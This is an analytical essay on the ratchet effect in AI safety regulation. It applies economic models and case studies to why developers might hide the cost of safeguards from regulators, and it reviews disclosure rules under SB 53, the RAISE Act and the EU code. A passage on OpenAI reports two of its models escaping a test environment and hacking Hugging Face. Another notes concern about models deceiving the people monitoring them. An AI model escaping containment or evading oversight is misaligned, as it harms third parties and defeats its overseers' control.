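A regulator's patience alone does not cause the problem. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) considers a principal who watches an agent's performance and decides when to end the relationship, while a bad agent can boost its performance to look like a good one. The bad agent is closer to a developer hiding danger than to one hiding cheap safeguards. In its model, when both sides become very patient at comparable rates, the principal might as well receive no information. If only the principal becomes more patient, the agent's performance still reveals something.

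### Learning when safeguards are worth little

In Gerardi and Maestri's model, the value of the worker's output never changes. In *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017), the value of the agent's work rises and falls over time and both sides observe it, while the agent's private cost stays fixed. The principal can then sometimes learn that cost step by step.

Suppose that in their two-period example, a regulator can pay a developer to run a safety test. The test is worth 10 in a dangerous year and 4 in a quiet one. It costs the developer either 2 or 6, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it costs 2. There are two years, and both sides give the second year twice the weight of the first.

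In a dangerous second year, a regulator that has not learned the developer's cost pays 6, so that either type will run the test. A low-cost developer spends 2 on the test and keeps 4. In a quiet second year the test isn't worth 6, so the regulator offers 2, and a low-cost developer gains nothing. A regulator that already knows the cost is 2 never pays more than 2. A low-cost developer therefore gains from hiding its cost only if the second year is dangerous.

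Now suppose the first year is quiet:

- If the chance of a dangerous second year is 25%, hiding is worth $2 \times 0.25 \times 4 = 2$. The regulator can offer 4, which covers a low-cost developer's cost and the gain it gives up. A high-cost developer refuses, so the regulator learns the cost.
- If the chance is 75%, hiding is worth 6, and the regulator would have to offer 8. A high-cost developer would accept that as well, so no offer separates the two. Nobody runs the test in the first year, even though a low-cost developer could have run it for less than it was worth.

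If the first year is dangerous, the regulator pays 6. Both types of developer accept, so the regulator doesn't learn which type it faces. It learns this only when the work is worth little now and will probably be worth little later.

Acharya and Ortner find that with more periods and more types, the principal can learn gradually, and they give conditions under which it eventually learns the agent's exact cost. From then on it pays only that cost and gets the work done whenever it is worthwhile, which is the principal's best possible outcome. This requires that the value of the work keeps returning to each of its levels, and that for every type except the one with the highest cost, hiding is unattractive enough at some level. If no such level exists, learning stops and the distortion can last for ever.

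#### Why the order of events can matter for ever

Some cases show *path dependence*, where the order of early shocks changes the long-run outcome even if the agent and its costs stay the same. Suppose the danger in the testing example eventually becomes permanently high. If a quiet spell with modest prospects comes first, the regulator learns that the test costs 2, and then gains 8 from it in every dangerous year. If permanent danger comes first, the regulator pays 6 for the test every year and gains only 4.

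Early events can have lasting effects even when no condition is permanent. Acharya and Ortner construct a case with three possible costs in which the principal may rule out the highest cost first. The principal then asks an agent with the middle cost to work more often. This gives an agent with the lowest cost more to gain from posing as a middle-cost agent, and the principal never tells the two apart. If the value of the work had fallen to its lowest level earlier, the principal would have identified the lowest-cost agent before the pretence became so attractive.

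Both sides must be able to see how valuable the work currently is. If only the principal knows, it may pretend that the value is low so that low-cost agents will reveal themselves for less pay. Acharya and Ortner note that the principal can still learn agents' costs in this case, but low-cost agents may only sometimes accept the offer that would reveal them. Developers could likewise suspect that an AI regulator with secret intelligence about an attack is pretending when it says that a safeguard is not urgent.

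### When neither side knows how hard the task is

A developer may be as unsure as the regulator about how difficult a new system will be to make safe. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) studies this situation. A principal and an agent begin with the same belief about whether a task is easy or hard. Both see the results, but only the agent knows how much effort went into them. Good results are more likely if the task is easy or if the agent works hard.

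The probabilities in one of their numerical examples show what the agent gains by shirking. With effort, the chance of success is 75% on an easy task and 50% on a hard one. Without effort, it is 50% and 25%. Suppose both sides start by thinking that the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the agent secretly shirks:

| | Principal's belief that the task is easy | Agent's belief that the task is easy |
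|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 50% | 50% |
| After a success | 60% | 67% |
| After a failure | 33% | 40% |

The principal updates as if the agent had worked hard, so it becomes too pessimistic whatever the result. On average, the probability it assigns to the task being easy falls to 43%. It then offers terms suited to a harder task, and the agent profits because it knows the principal is too pessimistic. The agent had no private information at the start but created some by shirking.

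To prevent this, the principal must make success more rewarding. If effort costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, then in the final period success must be worth 8 more to the agent than failure. In earlier periods, the agent also benefits from shirking because it misleads the principal. At a starting belief of 50% and without discounting, this benefit grows by about 0.13 for each later period. With 15 later periods it reaches 2, so success must be worth 16 more than failure.

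Bhaskar and Mailath prove that, under a condition on how effort and difficulty affect the results, the agent's benefit from shirking grows at least in proportion to the time remaining. This happens even though both sides see the same results and their beliefs gradually converge. A small disagreement in the last period gives the agent a reason to shirk in the period before. The principal responds with stronger incentives in that period, which make it more profitable for the agent to enter the period with better information than the principal has, so the principal must also strengthen incentives in earlier periods. Bhaskar and Mailath also show that, for some probabilities, the benefit would stay below a fixed limit without this feedback between periods, however long the relationship lasted.

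The principal's wage bill grows at least as fast, because the agent dislikes risk and wants compensation for pay that depends so heavily on results. In a long enough relationship, demanding effort in every period is never best for the principal.

This problem differs from persistence as defined above, because both sides keep the same belief and learn together when the agent works as expected. The harm is that the agent works less or the principal stops asking it to work. For AI, the regulator might eventually learn what is feasible, but developers would have put too little work into safeguards in the meantime.

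The outcome can reverse if the agent's opportunities elsewhere depend strongly on what others think it can do. Shirking then damages its reputation, and a longer future gives it more reason to work.

### Applying the models to frontier AI

Gerardi and Maestri, Acharya and Ortner, and Bhaskar and Mailath write about firms and workers, or principals and agents in general. The points below are inferred from their models, not from evidence of how AI developers behave.

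#### Models that last for months

The rapid turnover of AI models favours disclosure, because a developer has little to gain by hiding a cost that will soon be out of date. Gerardi and Maestri's thresholds give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a developer gives the next revision 95% of the weight it gives the present, but there is only a 50% chance that today's costs will still be informative by then. Its effective patience is about 0.48, just below the 0.5 at which the regulator in the example can learn in a bounded time. If the chance is 80%, effective patience is 0.76, and the regulator can no longer separate the types without driving one of them out. (This is only an approximation, since types in their model never change.)

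The cost of a particular filter may change completely in a year, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers, but a company's general skill at reducing the cost of safeguards could last through many generations of models. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) attributes the ratchet effect to this kind of positive correlation between present and future private information. Developers will therefore probably be more willing to disclose the cost of one safeguard than records that would show how good they are at reducing costs in general.

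Rapid change also makes disclosure less useful. If costs changed completely between revisions, developers could disclose everything without fear that it would lead to a stricter standard, but the regulator could not use the information to set the next one. The distortion would therefore persist even with full disclosure. In the previous section's example without payments, the regulator would set a standard of 6 every time, although the right standard was always either 8 or 4.

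If regulators review standards every two years, as the experts behind the European code suggested, what they learn could be out of date before they can use it. More frequent revisions would let them use it sooner, but would also give developers more reason to hide information from them.

#### Danger that is expected to grow

Acharya and Ortner's model suggests that a regulator should try to learn the cost of a safeguard before it is urgently needed. While AI models are still too weak to help with a certain kind of attack, a developer might readily show that it can block such help cheaply.

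But this works only if the developer expects the danger to remain low for some time. If it expects next year's models to be much more capable, it has good reason to hide its costs even while the danger is low, like the developer facing a 75% chance of a dangerous second year. The widespread expectation of rapid progress in AI therefore makes lasting ignorance of those costs more likely.

Dangerous capabilities are also unlikely to disappear once they are widely available. This resembles the case in which permanent danger ends the principal's chance to learn. If the analogy holds, what regulators learn in the first few years could affect standards long afterwards, and a later government with the same powers might not be able to learn what an earlier one missed.

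#### Developers who are unsure of their own systems

A developer that does not yet know whether a system will be hard to make safe has less to hide at the start. But Bhaskar and Mailath's result suggests it may still do too little safety work, so that the regulator will blame the poor results on the difficulty of the problem.

Short product lives should limit this distortion. When the agent discounts the future, the benefit of shirking grows with the discounted length of the relationship, not the number of periods. An endless relationship counts as only two periods if each period has half the weight of the one before, and as ten if each has 90% of the weight. The distortion should therefore be mild for work on a single model and more serious for research whose difficulty carries over from one generation to the next, such as finding reliable ways to monitor AI systems.

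A regulator may also be able to manage some of this uncertainty without getting the developer to reveal what it knows. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm, such as an AI developer, that learns privately about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up risks making a dangerous technology irreversible, while waiting delays its benefits. An adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the ways the firm might learn and the things it might want. Other policies give the same guarantee, but a regulator can carry out only the speed limit without committing in advance.

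#### Governments that change

*Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) gives changes of leadership as one reason why a principal may not keep its promises, as Laffont and Tirole do, but shows how the principal can still earn trust. The principal deals with many agents, who can all see whether it keeps its word. If it exploits one agent who has revealed low costs, the others stop revealing anything. If the players are patient enough, either no agents ever reveal their costs or all of them do, a few at a time. They have to do so gradually because the principal keeps its promises only while it still has something to learn.

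Each generation of AI models creates new private information, which gives the regulator a reason to keep its promises. If developers' private information never changed, this arrangement would be fragile, because a regulator dealing with 5 to 15 companies would soon have little left to learn and therefore little reason to keep its word. A government that expects to lose office before the next generation arrives also has much less reason to do so.

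Short terms of office could affect developers' effort as well as their candour. Bhaskar and Mailath consider a series of principals who each serve for one period and do not care what their successors learn. In one of their numerical examples, the principal finds it worthwhile to induce effort when the agent has one, two or four periods left, but not three or five. A developer may work harder now if it expects a later regulator to demand little, because it would gain nothing by misleading that regulator.

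## How competition between firms changes the incentive to hold back

The models so far have mostly had one firm and one regulator, so a stricter standard can only cost the firm money. But AI developers compete with each other, and a stricter standard applies to their competitors too. A developer with cheap safeguards might want one to raise its rivals' costs. If so, the argument's third premise, that developers gain more from a laxer future standard than from showing what they know, would be false for the developers whose information is most useful.

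### Carmakers and the Clean Air Act

In 1988 the economist Dennis Yao modelled US rules on car exhausts by treating the industry as a single decision-maker, with no competition between carmakers. The industry chooses how much to invest in cleaner technology, and the regulator cannot commit to a standard. According to Puller's summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), the industry invests too little if the regulator does not fully know the industry's potential to innovate. Slow progress can then look like evidence that the industry cannot meet the standard.

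The history behind the model partly fits it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, describe how a 1970 law required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Experts thought these targets were beyond existing technology. The carmakers objected, and the government postponed the deadlines several times. In 1977 Congress moved the last deadline to 1981 and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

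Amano and Ohashi, in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, add that a major manufacturer announced it could meet the new standards two months after the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to extend the deadlines. The Justice Department had accused the carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in pollution-control equipment, partly by setting up joint research ventures and agreeing to share patents. The companies settled the case. If the accusation was right, Yao was reasonable to treat the industry as a single decision-maker, because a carmaker that has to share its patents gains little by inventing something first.

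The patent record doesn't suggest that carmakers suppressed research from the start. Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, when the law was new and strict. They began to fall in the mid-1970s, stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, and rose again around the time Congress passed another strict law in 1990. Lee and colleagues measured strictness by the cost of the required equipment and found that stricter rules went with more patenting in 1970–73 and 1990–93. In 1978–81, after the delay, the relationship was weakly negative.

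The fall could mean that carmakers invested less once they expected to win delays, or that they had already made the main inventions. Lee and colleagues think the industry may have developed the three-way catalyst, which could meet the original standards, before Congress granted the 1977 delay, but may have strongly believed that it could not perfect the device in time. In that case the carmakers were sincere in saying they could not meet the deadline. Patents cannot show whether they were, because a patent shows that a company has invented something but not how soon it could fit the invention to every car.

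Parts suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard also patented more under the strict laws. A company that makes catalysts will sell more of them under a stricter standard, so it has no reason to hide that they work.

### Puller's four stages

Puller puts competition back into the problem with a game in four stages:

1. The regulator announces a standard that every firm will have to meet.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on making compliance cheaper.
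3. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard to the level that is now best for society.
4. The firms compete for customers, with costs that depend on the final standard and on their own technology.

The model assumes no private information. The regulator knows every firm's costs and sees every innovation, so a firm can decline to develop a cheap technology but cannot conceal one. The model therefore bears directly on whether firms will look for cheaper safeguards, but only indirectly on whether they will disclose them.

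Innovation lowers a firm's cost of meeting any given standard. But it also leads the regulator to tighten the standard in stage three. That raises the firm's own costs, which is the ratchet effect, and it raises its competitors' costs, which is good for the firm. In Puller's example with two firms selling the same product, firm $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{(1 - 2c_i + c_j)^2}{9}$$

before research spending, where $c_i$ is its cost per unit, $c_j$ is its competitor's, and 1 is the most any customer would pay. The firm's own cost counts twice as much as its competitor's. A tighter standard therefore increases the firm's profit only if it raises the competitor's unit cost more than twice as much as its own. The condition is easier to meet in a larger market: with ten firms of this kind, the standard has to raise the other nine firms' costs only about 11% more than the firm's own.

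Puller solves the game numerically for a monopolist and for two identical firms:

| | Harm per unit removed by the standard | Innovation | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, regulator can commit | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopolist, regulator cannot commit | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator can commit | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator cannot commit | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

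In Puller's model, the monopolist doesn't innovate at all if the regulator cannot commit. For every dollar that a little innovation would save the monopolist at the old standard, the regulator's tightening would add about $1.35 to its costs, so it would be paying for research that made it worse off.

With two firms, the tighter standard adds only about 53 cents to the innovator's costs for every dollar it saves, because the regulator bases the common standard on both firms' technology and one firm's progress moves it less. The innovator keeps roughly half of its saving, and its competitor's costs rise by the same 53 cents. A firm that held back would also risk facing a tighter standard anyway if the other firm innovated.

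This protection disappears if competitors can easily copy the innovation. In Puller's model, a fraction of each firm's technology spills over to the other. When 40% spills over, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80% it stops. Welfare falls by much less than innovation because the regulator still sets a fairly strict standard, which removes 90% of the harm per unit.

#### When a regulator that cannot commit gets more innovation

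Puller also studies firms with unequal costs. He holds one firm's basic compliance cost at 0.25 and raises the other's step by step to 0.90.

When the gap between the firms' costs is small, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the weaker firm competitive, so the stronger firm has almost no reason to innovate more. Once the weaker firm's cost reaches 0.6, the stronger firm innovates heavily because this leads the regulator to set a standard that drives the weaker firm out. When the weaker firm's cost is above about 0.8, the regulator prefers not to regulate, and both firms stay in the market and pollute.

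When the weaker firm's cost is between 0.55 and 0.75, the stronger firm innovates more if the regulator cannot commit than if it can. A committed regulator will not respond to innovation, so the stronger firm can't raise the standard by innovating. But for most of this range, the extra innovation is profitable because it makes the stronger firm a monopolist. For AI, the public might get better safeguards but fewer developers. Once only one developer is left, it has no reason to innovate before the next revision, like Puller's monopolist.

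Puller warns that his results depend on the formulas and numbers he chose, and he doesn't try to generalise them. They support a narrower lesson, that in a competitive industry a regulator's inability to commit does not by itself show that firms will hold back.

### Companies that wanted stricter rules

Some companies do seem to have innovated to bring on regulation. Puller describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency standards. A vice-president of Maytag, a competitor, said Whirlpool thought it could use regulation to its competitive advantage. When the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that requiring all firms to match the leading firm's efficiency would harm competition. The same concern makes the regulator in Puller's model hold back when firms' costs differ a little.

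The chemical company DuPont had a larger lead. It made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, in a market where smaller manufacturers were pushing prices down. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements, and its smaller competitors were far behind. It supported the limits in the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to phase out CFCs, and later announced it would start its own phase-out a year early. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said the difficulties in the negotiations were all about which companies would gain an edge.

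Competitors and officials are not neutral judges of a company's motives, and DuPont may also have worried about the ozone layer. But DuPont, a leading manufacturer, helped show that replacements were feasible, and that matters more to regulators than its motives.

Firms that volunteer information to a regulator can be selective about what they disclose, as the oil company Unocal was. In 1991 it gave California's air regulator research showing that refiners could make petrol cleaner fairly cheaply, but it did not mention that it was seeking patents on the same formulas. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's research, and Unocal announced the patents only in 1995. Courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent. A regulator that hears only from the company with the most to gain may therefore set a standard that suits that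 company but is too expensive for its competitors.

### Competition in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues tested the ratchet effect with 159 participants, mainly engineering and business students in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played able workers who rented it. A computer played the less able workers, who made up two-thirds of all workers. In the first stage, every worker paid a low rent and chose high or low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's ability, then chose a low or high rent for the second stage, which lasted twice as long.

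An able worker earned more by hiding their ability, as long as the firm was fooled into keeping the rent low. Producing a lot earned the worker 35 in the first stage and, if the firm responded with a high rent, 34 in the second, for a total of 69. Producing little earned only 22.5 in the first stage but 70 in the second if the firm kept the rent low, for a total of 92.5.

| | Able workers who produced little | Firms that charged a high rent after high output |
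|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 171 of 280 (61%) | 98 of 106 (92%) |
| Two firms for each worker | 0 of 180 | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Two workers for each firm | 19 of 164 (12%) | 136 of 145 (94%) |

In practice rounds without a second stage, able workers in the one-to-one sessions chose high output 65 times out of 70. They understood that high output paid more, and most of them gave it up only when the firm could use it against them later.

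When two firms competed for each worker, an able worker could refuse a high rent and go to the other firm, and at least one firm offered a low rent in 174 of 180 cases. When two workers competed for each firm, hiding ability by producing less was risky. After low output, firms turned to the other worker 37% of the time, and they often charged a high rent anyway.

The worker in this experiment corresponds to an AI developer and the firm to a regulator, so two firms competing for one worker resemble two countries competing to host a developer. Puller studied a different kind of competition, between firms selling to the same customers. When two countries compete to host a developer, it can be open about what it can do because neither country can penalize it for its honesty. But the information then does little for safety, because the experiment's firms mostly did not act on what they learned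 about which workers were more able.

Two workers competing for one firm are more like developers competing for a government contract. Here the firms obtained the information and also used it. A safety regulator for a whole market is usually in a weaker position, because it can't replace a developer that performs badly.

The experiment was also simple, with only two levels of output and two rents. Charness and colleagues report that an earlier, more complicated experiment found little sign of the ratchet effect because most participants revealed how much they could produce. Another experiment, which included Chinese factory managers, did find the effect, although participants took time to learn to hold back. AI developers have lawyers and policy staff to consider the consequences of a disclosure, so they are unlikely to make the mistakes that inexperienced participants made.

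### Televisions in Japan

Amano and Ohashi studied television manufacturers under a rule that gave them a reason to hold back. Japan's Top Runner programme in effect required every television sold after a certain date to be as efficient as the best one on sale when the government set the standard. The government set the standard in about February 2009 and enforced it from April 2012. A manufacturer that released an unusually efficient television before February 2009 would raise the future standard for itself and its competitors.

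The data cover 854 television models, and six manufacturers accounted for 97% of sales. Just after February 2009, the efficiency of the best new models jumped, as if manufacturers had been waiting. The jump appeared among full-HD televisions but not lower-resolution ones, for which manufacturers' costs of adding efficiency varied about five times as much. This pattern fits Puller's theory, in which manufacturers with similar costs hold back, but when costs differ widely the leader has a reason to push the standard up.

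Amano and Ohashi then checked whether the leaders really had that reason. They estimated customers' preferences and manufacturers' costs, and simulated a standard 10% stricter than the actual one. To separate the two incentives, they applied the stricter standard to the manufacturer alone in one simulation and to its competitors alone in another. For the manufacturers with the most efficient televisions, yearly profits changed as follows:

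| Who faces the stricter standard | Full-HD group | Lower-resolution group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −$6.42 million | −$19.06 million |
| Only the manufacturer itself | −$6.37 million | −$18.84 million |
| Only its competitors | −$0.015 million | −$0.195 million |

Even a leader exempt from the stricter standard gained nothing from imposing it on others. The standard forced competitors to sell efficient televisions, and they did so at fairly low prices, which took customers from the leader. To offset its own compliance costs, a leader would have needed its market share to grow by 21.5% in the lower-resolution group and by 154% in the full-HD group.

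Puller's model leaves this out because he assumes that customers don't care about the improvement the standard requires, but television buyers cared a great deal about efficiency. When customers value an improvement, a common standard makes competitors copy the leader's selling point.

The missing jump among lower-resolution televisions therefore needs another explanation. Amano and Ohashi suggest that the technology was already mature and cheap, so firms gained more from selling efficient models straight away than from a laxer standard three years later. If so, the immediate gain from good performance ($R$ in the earlier example) outweighed the future cost.

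The study's profit figures come from a market model that takes the pace of technical progress as given, so they cover when manufacturers sold better televisions but not whether they developed fewer of them. Even so, this test is the closest of these to the case of AI developers, since it involves a few large companies, fast technical change and a common standard based on what companies show they can do.

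#### One leader or the whole industry

Top Runner allowed a single product to set the standard for everyone. *Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) models a regulator who becomes more likely to tighten a pollution standard as more firms become able to meet it. The paper finds that this regulator does more to encourage firms to develop a new technology than a regulator who ignores how many firms could comply.

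One plausible reason is that a firm that innovates alone is then unlikely to face a stricter rule immediately. But if competition is intense, a regulator who tightens the rule too readily can discourage firms from developing the technology, even though more firms will adopt it once it exists.

The European code for AI developers is closer to Top Runner on this point, since it often calls for developers to match the state of the art, which one company can advance alone. Even basing the standard on how many companies had adopted a practice would not reduce a single company's influence much, because the strictest rules cover so few companies.

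### AI companies that ask for regulation

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect them with stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

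OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to want a rule. The month before, two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then spent heavily on better security and said this had delayed its research. After that, a developer might reasonably want its competitors to take the same precautions, both because their models could do similar damage and because a competitor that skips the precautions can move faster. The second reason is commercial, but it applies even if the rule burdens competitors no more than it burdens OpenAI.

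OpenAI may instead have wanted a competitive advantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could form a "moat" against smaller companies, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had already paid for much of the engineering, so a rule would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. In 2025, OpenAI had argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

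But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Unless California extends those duties to smaller developers, they would fall on other large developers, whose costs are probably much closer to OpenAI's. The television study suggests that a company gains little from a stricter standard when its rivals have similar costs.

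OpenAI's request is also weak evidence against the ratchet effect, because a developer can push for one requirement while keeping quiet about how easily it could meet a stricter one. The company told California that monitoring was necessary, but not that it was cheap, and said that better security was expensive.

#### Competitors that cannot use the same safeguard

Costs differ greatly between companies that run their models on their own computers and companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports an estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones in September 2026. Many of the open-weight models are Chinese, and they are cheaper to run. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing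 of American companies' appeals for a slower pace suspicious, though she thinks their worries about safety are real.

A rule requiring a filter like Anthropic's classifiers could divide the market. OpenAI or Google could probably run a similar filter at a similar cost, so Anthropic would gain little over them. An open-weight developer can't keep the filter on, because its users run the model themselves and can remove it, so the rule might amount to a ban for that developer. Relative to open-weight developers, Anthropic's position would be closer to DuPont's than to the television manufacturers'.

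A developer's incentive to hold back also depends on whether its customers value the safety measure. A filter against chemical weapons mainly protects people other than the customer, as in Puller's model, so requiring one wouldn't take away much of a selling point. But customers will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete their files or leak their data. A developer that leads in that kind of safety would lose some of its advantage if a regulator made its competitors match it.

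Competition therefore weakens the third premise for some safeguards but not for others. Developers have most reason to promote safeguards that their competitors would find much harder to adopt, and least reason to reveal cheap ones that every competitor could copy. Yet the cheap, easily copied safeguards are often better candidates for a common standard from the public's point of view. Regulators may hear a lot from developers and still be misled about which safeguards are cheap.

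Cooperation between developers could strengthen the incentive to hold back. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, warned in Tom's Hardware against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". If the leading companies agreed among themselves on which safeguards were feasible, they would resemble the industry in Yao's model, and no competitor would be left to contradict them. Puller thinks joint research need not have this effect as long as companies can also do their own.

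### Low effort without a ratchet

A general-purpose developer may also do less safety work because the law puts the duty on someone else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example to medicine. The developer chooses a safety level first, and the specialist can then raise it. They share the revenue, which increases with the final safety level.

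A made-up example using their formulas shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each company earns 2 for every unit of final safety, and adding $x$ units costs a company $x^2$. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the final level is 2 and each makes a profit of $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a final level of at least 1.6. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. It then earns $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$ at no cost, which is better than 3. The specialist still makes a profit of 0.64, so it complies. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.6.

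The result changes if the regulator sets minimum levels for both companies. Suppose the developer must provide at least 1.2 and the specialist must bring the total to 2.4. Each adds 1.2 and makes a profit of 3.36. Both do better than without regulation, because each benefits from the other's extra effort and the rule guarantees that effort. Laufer and colleagues find that similar gains are possible more generally, and that weak rules for specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of settings.

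This is free-riding rather than a ratchet effect. The developer cuts its effort because the specialist has to make up the difference. It hides nothing and doesn't expect the regulator to revise the standard. A promise not to tighten the rules later would therefore not restore the developer's effort, but a duty on the developer itself would.

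## What AI developers know that regulators do not

The ratchet effect can arise only if developers have information that regulators lack. The argument's first premise is that they do, and that a safety standard should depend on some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes these information asymmetries from gaps in scientific understanding. A developer knows what data it used to train a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but it often can't explain why the model produced a particular output. A disclosure law could give a regulator the test results, but it couldn't supply explanations that developers themselves don't have.

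Few outsiders can learn what developers know by building a comparable model. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared what four sets of rules required of developers as of January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They studied the texts, not how regulators apply them. What the law compels depends on the kind of information, and so does the likely error in the standard if the developer hides it:

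| Private information | Who else may know | What the law makes the developer report | Likely error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | Invited testers | Quarterly risk summaries in California and New York | Too lax |
| What a safeguard costs | Competitors with a similar one | Nothing specific | Too lax if it is cheap, too strict if it is expensive |
| How well a safeguard works | Outside testers and attackers | A safety framework, with more detail at release | Too lax if it often fails |
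| Test results and incidents | Testing partners and victims | Summaries of results, and incidents that meet a narrow definition | Too lax if they are bad, too strict if they are reassuring |
| How the company uses its own models | Employees | Quarterly risk summaries in California and New York | Too lax, or no standard at all |

Developers have the most reason to hide that their systems are dangerous or that safeguards are cheap. A developer whose test results are reassuring or whose safeguards are expensive would usually want the regulator to know, although it may struggle to prove this or may not want competitors to see the details.

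### Models that outsiders have not seen

Outsiders learned of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026 because the company had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store (Fortune, 2026). By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using another model, which the company called "Model 2" and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic itself disclosed this model in a risk report.

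NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* summarises an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, but some of the evidence was public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

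A published proof written by a model shows that the model can do mathematics at least that difficult, but not whether it could plan a cyberattack or deceive the people monitoring it, which matters more for a safety standard. A regulator who judges danger by the best public model will set a standard that is too lax for the more capable models companies already use internally.

AI companies rely on their own models for important work. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, a figure the company volunteered. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with more access, for example to company code or the systems that train new models. Only employees are there to see an internal model misbehave, whereas customers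 and researchers can notice when a public one does.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also review such assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The summary comes without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking it. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to anyone outside the company.

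The European code calls for detailed model reports only for models placed on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process. The AI Act may reach further. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the law's articles, treats a model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which could include a system for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models used for real work, but nobody has yet tested the limits.

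#### Needing information to ask for information

A regulator can demand information only about companies and models that the law covers. Whether the law covers a model may depend on how much computation went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it. Kwon and Casper observe that the regulator often lacks these facts. Under the federal bill, for example, officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that define a trained model), but they would first have to know whom to ask. European regulators can also request extra documentation, but they face the same difficulty.

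If officials must suspect something before they can ask about it, they will have more trouble finding models than finding companies. So few companies train frontier models that a regulator could probably list them without special powers, and the RAISE Act requires large developers to register anyway. But a register of companies doesn't show which models they have or how capable those models are. A law could solve most of this problem by requiring every listed company to describe its most capable internal models at regular intervals, whether or not officials suspect anything.

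Even an honest description can soon go out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable. But the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose, and it may have judged each one minor.

### What a safeguard costs and whether it works

None of the duties that Kwon and Casper describe requires a developer to disclose what a safeguard costs. Regulators could learn how cheap Anthropic's classifiers had become because Anthropic published the figures. The law therefore does least to obtain information about costs, which is central to the ratchet effect.

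Companies also seldom say much about their training data. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering this data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. But a regulator who doesn't know what the data contains will find it hard to judge how much filtering would achieve, or what useful knowledge the model would lose. Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding such details, including security and protection from competitors. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic explains that it removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse its models or were commercially sensitive, and that some outside reviewers would see the full text.

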